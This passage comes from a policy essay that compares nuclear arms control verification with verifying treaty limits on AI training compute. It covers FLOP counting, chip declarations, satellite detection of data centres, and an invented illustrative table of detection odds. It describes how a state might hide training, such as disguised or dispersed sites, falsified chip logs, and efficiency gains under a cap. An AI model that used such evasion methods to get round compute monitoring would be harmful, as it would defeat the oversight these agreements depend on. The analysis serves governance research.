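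Nitze and Carlucci expected hidden SS-20s to lose their value over time because nobody could test them, but a government could use hidden chips every day. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, 1,000 H100s could do after two years what 9,000 could do at the start. The starting count would therefore matter more each year, at least until the chips wore out.

Richard Shelby's standard would require the agencies to detect a training run just above the limit. Before the agencies could estimate their chances of doing so, the two countries would have to agree on how to count operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers, the speed used in *My picture of the present in AI*. A year on 10,000 chips could count as 1.25 × 10²⁶ or 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on which speed is used. The countries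 would also have to agree on how to treat further training of existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for models that existed before the treaty took effect.

A complete ban on training might be easier to monitor at declared sites than a limit. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that inspectors could check that chips run only permitted models, which is arguably less demanding than checking that training stays below a certain amount. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, zero was the hardest limit to check. But a ban on training would not reveal undeclared sites, and even a small secret run would give the cheater something that a complying country could not have. Shelby's demand for precision would therefore be more reasonable under a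 ban than under a limit of 10²⁶.

Dianne Feinstein's approach calls for two estimates of the chance of finding the same secret project, one with the agreement and one without it. Declarations and inspections under the agreement would make the project easier to find, but the limit would also give a company more reason to hide a data centre. The estimate without the agreement should include whatever the agencies learn now because nobody is hiding it.

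Christopher Bond's alternative, an agreement only to exchange information, also has an AI counterpart. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Daley calls the warning this would provide "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but thinks it would reduce the risk of surprise. Supporters of a cap would have to show that it was better than both this kind of agreement and no agreement.

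### Where nuclear experience helps

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and made one of the fullest cases for learning from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Baker's conclusion that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. This would require governments to focus on things they can check, such as chips, and to develop the methods and institutions in advance.

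The concentration of the chip supply supports Baker's view. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from TSMC, so monitors could start with the company's output, subtract the declared chips and investigate the difference. The United States could not do this with SS-20 missiles, because the only production records were in the Soviet Union. The method is weaker for chips that TSMC sold before tracking began and for chips that China makes itself.

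Large sites are also hard to hide, and declarations give monitors something to compare with other evidence. To go undetected, a false list of chips would have to match the sales records, the building's power supply and its cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether nuclear declarations are complete as well as correct. Completeness is harder to check, because consistent records at ten declared sites would be good evidence about those sites but weak evidence that no eleventh site existed.

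Panda and James McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI researchers often mix two nuclear models. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear programmes to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. Arms control treaties let rival governments check each other's promises about weapons. Inspecting a declared data centre is more like the IAEA's work, while searching a rival's territory for a secret one is closer to the SS-20 problem. Successful inspections of declared data centres would not show that intelligence agencies could find secret ones.

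### Where the comparison breaks down

By 1979 the United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from satellites for almost two decades. Analysts had seen several generations of missiles and had learned from some of their own mistakes. Today's analysts have far less experience looking for secret AI projects, so even a carefully reasoned estimate would have few past cases to draw on.

Data centres also have many lawful uses. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos, which are large and distinctive, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI data centres are somewhere in between. The building may be obvious, but its chips can serve customers one week and train a banned model the next. To tell these uses apart, inspectors might need records that reveal commercial or military secrets. Better analysis could lead the inspected country to refuse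 to share those records, because inspectors could learn more from them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes one possible remedy, which Hickey drew in 2024 from the INF Treaty. Developers could make permitted AI systems easier to tell apart from restricted ones. That would help at declared sites, much as the inspection rules at Votkinsk helped distinguish SS-25s from banned missiles.

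Better training methods can let developers build more capable models without exceeding a compute limit, and no inspector could prevent this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits that seemed safe with the methods of mid-2025, though it would prefer to limit what models can do. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods could reduce this to 10²⁶. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model without breaking the limit in the example. The Soviet Union did something similar under SALT I when it put the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos.

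backslashN thought Anthropic's figures were very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov's reply is right as far as it goes, but nobody knows that amount, and it will probably fall.

Finally, inspectors could watch an SS-20 being destroyed, but a trained model is a file, and they could not be sure that a government had deleted every copy. Daley writes that if monitors detect a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found numerical patterns matching restricted Blackwell chips in six models that Chinese companies had released since April 2026. This evidence came late because the method needs the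 finished model, which a secret project would not publish.

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) reports that some critics reject the comparison more broadly because they think it distracts from finding new approaches to AI's unusual risks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more moderate conclusion by Vermeer, who compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering and found that none was a perfect fit but each offered useful lessons.

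An article from the National Institute for Public Policy objects that China would sign an AI agreement intending to cheat, while American companies would obey the law. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that verification could give each country confidence in the other's commitments. This is partly a disagreement about Chinese intentions, which better sensors would not resolve. Panda and McKeon likewise think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology.

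### A specimen estimate

The agreement, the agencies and all the probabilities in the following estimate are invented for illustration, although the public evidence suggests that large sites would be easier to find than small ones. The range in brackets shows how uncertain the analysts are. The false-alarm rate is the chance that they would wrongly report such a violation over the same period if China were complying.

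**Illustrative estimate: US ability to monitor China's compliance with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP**

| Provision and violation | Chance of detection | False-alarm rate | Main evidence | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit at declared sites: a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 85% (65–95%) within three months of the start | 5% | Inspections, chip logs and power records | Agency A says 60%, because China could falsify the logs |
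| Chip declaration: 100,000 H100s missing from the list | 40% (20–60%) within a year | 15% | Factory output, sales records and smuggling cases | Agency B says the starting count is too uncertain for an estimate |
| Ban on undeclared sites: one site with 100,000 H100s | 85% (70–95%) within a year of the start of construction | 5% | Satellite images, construction and power supply | None |
| Ban on undeclared sites: one disguised site with 10,000 H100s | 30% (15–50%) within ten months of the start of training | 10% | Mainly informants and intercepted messages | Agency A says 15%, because few people would need to know |
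| Ban on undeclared sites: 10,000 H100s spread over 20 buildings | 20% (5–40%) within ten months of the start of training | 10% | Informants, equipment orders and network traffic | Agency B says 35%, because more sites would mean more leaks |

The estimate would be valid for one year. The agencies would revise it sooner if new methods substantially reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model, because they might then have to look for much smaller sites.

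Speaking to the Senate, a supporter could truthfully say that the agencies had an 85 percent chance of finding a large secret data centre within a year, and an opponent that the agencies would probably miss a 10,000-chip project until it had broken the limit. In 1979 the White House and its critics could each quote the Intelligence Committee's findings on SALT II in much the same way.

A senator with this estimate, however, could see that the supporter had left out the smaller site and that the opponent had not said it would be only 25 percent over the limit after a year. The senator could then ask whether 25 percent mattered, a question for AI experts and military planners rather than for the people who interpret satellite photographs.

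Senators could also use the numbers to judge how much an alarm, or the lack of one, should change their estimates. Suppose a senator initially sees a 20 percent chance that China is running the single 10,000-chip site. An alarm raises that chance to 43 percent, and no alarm lowers it only to 16 percent. A senator who shares the National Institute for Public Policy's suspicion might start at 90 percent and would still be at 88 percent if the agencies reported nothing, so monitoring this weak could never reassure that senator.

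### What would narrow the disagreement

Some of the uncertainty comes from a lack of practice, and governments could practise before they negotiate a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that technical tools for checking what chips are doing are not ready for use. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools could let some data centres keep operating, which would make an agreement less costly.

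Two governments could begin with trial declarations. Each would list the chips at a few sites, and the other would compare the list with sales records, electricity use and the results of an inspection. Analysts should write down their own count before they see the list. The CIA's final SS-20 estimate was a poor check on the Soviet declaration because the agency had already seen the declaration when it made the estimate.

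Companies could test parts of the process sooner. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies keep a database of how they use their chips, with the hours, model and purpose of each job. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. That might be good enough to tell whether a company had slowed its research. But for a company with a million H100s, 6 percent equals 60,000 chips, enough to break the 10²⁶ limit in about seven weeks. A trial would show whether 6 percent is realistic, and senators could then decide whether it was precise enough for a particular agreement.

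Exercises would help estimate how likely the US is to detect undeclared sites. One team would try to hide a project, with a realistic budget and roughly as much knowledge of US intelligence methods as China probably has. Another team would look for it without knowing how many projects there were. The exercise should include ordinary data centres and factories, so that it measures false alarms as well as detections. In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee made a similar proposal, that outside experts design ways to evade SALT II.

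Even a fairly large exercise would leave some uncertainty. If the searchers found 12 of 20 hidden projects, their success rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 81 percent. An exercise in the United States also could not reproduce the secrecy of an authoritarian state, where informants would face greater danger. Still, the result would be better evidence than Clymer's satellite test of four small data centres.

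Daley suggests short, repeated tests involving governments, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists. The testers would agree in advance on how a cheater might behave and publish the uncertainty in their results, but keep the most useful evasion methods secret. The nuclear test ban provides a precedent, since an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of its monitoring system. AI researchers probably do not have that long, but they could run the first tests without waiting for a treaty.

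Governments could also publish how large a violation they would consider significant. The IAEA, for example, treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity and aims to detect the diversion of that much unused plutonium within a month. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs set such a threshold for the 150-kiloton limit, but the Chiefs declined to set one for START. No institution is responsible for setting a threshold for AI, so Congress would have to assign that responsibility before the agencies wrote their estimate.

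A threshold in FLOP would need regular revision as training methods improved. One based on measuring the models themselves might last longer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to set limits partly according to how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. But Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that this measure ignores the later stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Monitors would also need access to the model, which they would not have at a secret site.

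Publishing a threshold would tell a potential cheater roughly how much the other side might tolerate. The agencies could reduce this risk by keeping secret how likely they were to detect particular methods. But without a stated threshold, opponents could demand the detection of ever smaller violations, and supporters could call any missed violation unimportant. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. An AI threshold would also be a political judgment, but senators could debate it before they knew which violations the agencies were likely to miss.
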